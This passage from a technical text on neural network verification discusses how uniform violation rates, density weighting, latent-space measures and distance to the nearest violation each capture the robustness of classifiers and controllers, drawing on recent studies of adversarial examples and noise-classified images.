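The highest resolution has 39 times as many pixels as the lowest, so the total distance rose even though the change per pixel fell. For the food photographs, the total distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Distances between whole images grow by a factor of about 6, however, so the attacks became smaller relative to the images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design is the main cause.

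Other recent work is similarly cautious. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometry to a specific type of network with random weights rather than to all classifiers.

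### Noise that networks recognise

A point drawn uniformly at random from a pixel cube looks like television static. With 784 pixels, the chance that its average brightness is below 1/4 is less than 10⁻⁴². Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so a violation rate over the whole cube gives almost no information about them.

Networks can nevertheless classify noise with high confidence. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from uniform noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a standard network, the resulting images still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results even for a prompt of random letters.

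Among 18 networks, the ones that resisted attacks better had class regions with fewer dimensions, and random noise had to move farther to reach those regions. Even the most robust networks had regions with about 250 dimensions. Only a few of their classes, such as horse, dog and deer, produced recognisable pictures.

Even a tiny ball extends in all 3,072 directions, so the number of dimensions does not establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that each class region fills much of the cube. Their samples also began as uniform noise, which varies in every direction, and kept most of that variation if they moved only a short way. The link between dimension and distance is therefore partly a result of the sampling method. The experiment does show that a region where the network is confident can lie close to random noise and contain nothing a person would recognise.

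### Weighting by realistic inputs

One remedy is to weight each violation by how likely the input is. If the real density is never more than M times the uniform density, the real probability of a violation is at most M times the violation rate. Suppose the real inputs are uniformly distributed over a box that covers half of each input's permitted range. With n inputs, M is then 2ⁿ, which is 32 for five inputs, so a violation rate of 0.15% means the real probability of a violation is at most 4.8%. With 784 inputs, M is about 10²³⁶, and no measurable violation rate gives a useful guarantee.

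The result can depend heavily on the chosen distribution. In *PRBench*, at a noise level of 0.12, the standard network classified 47% of copies correctly with uniform noise, 31% with Gaussian noise and 30% with Laplace noise, which produces large values more often. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative risk estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown. A full distribution over images is much harder to specify than a noise model because it has to describe which images occur.

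### Measuring in a latent space

A generative model offers a partial solution. It turns a short list of random numbers, the latent variables, into a realistic image. The violation rate can then be defined as the probability that a random latent point produces a violating image. If the generator is also a ReLU network, feeding its output into the classifier gives one larger ReLU network with few inputs. Its violating set is a union of polytopes in the latent space, where the methods for low dimensions apply.

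Violations that are rare under this measure can still be close to many inputs. Fawzi and others proved in 2018 that any classifier has adversarial examples when a smooth generator produces the images from Gaussian latent variables. By the isoperimetric inequality, if 1% of latent points give violations, at least half of all latent points lie within 2.33 of one. If the image moves by at most L for each unit of latent distance, the corresponding images are within 2.33L of a violating image.

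A latent measure also counts only images that the generator can produce. An attacker who changes individual pixels usually creates an image outside that set, and such images have latent probability zero.

### Distance to the nearest violation

Distance to the nearest violation is a more direct measure against an attacker than the violation rate. It is measured from a particular input, while the violation rate describes a whole region. In the two-input example, the input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25 from the nearest violation and (0.5, 0.1) is only 0.07 away, although both lie in a square with a violation rate of 31.25%.

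Given a complete list of violating polytopes, a program can find the distance from an input to each one by convex optimization and take the smallest. Without the list, computing the exact distance is NP-hard in general. An attack that finds a violation gives an upper bound on the distance, since a closer violation might exist. A verifier can give a lower bound by proving that a ball or box around the input is safe.

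Distance has the opposite weakness to volume. It is the same for a single nearby violation as for a half-space of violations equally far away, even though random noise would almost never hit the single violation and might often land in the half-space.

### Where uniform volume is a reasonable choice

The uniform measure is easiest to defend for controllers with a few physical inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks with three or five inputs in earlier sections. The input ranges have a physical meaning, most combinations of values can occur, and the factor M is small enough for the violation rate to give a useful bound on the real failure probability. An engineer who doesn't yet know how often each situation will arise can also use the rate to compare two versions of a controller.

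Uniform sampling is harder to defend for the robot in the previous section. The robot's neighbouring distance readings are usually similar in a real room, but uniform sampling makes them independent. Most of the volume therefore consists of readings from rooms that the robot will never enter.

For images, uniform volume is a reasonable way to describe noise in a small box around a given picture if the sensor noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The result then applies to that noise, and assessing attacks also requires a distance.

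Even with few inputs, the violation rate depends on the coordinates. Converting an input from metres to kilometres doesn't affect the rate, but a non-linear change of coordinates can. For example, if a controller receives another vehicle's position as a distance and a direction, positions within half the maximum distance make up half of the input volume but only a quarter of the area on the ground. A controller that fails only at close range therefore has a higher violation rate in these coordinates than in a map's x and y, so reports of a violation rate need to include the coordinates and ranges used.
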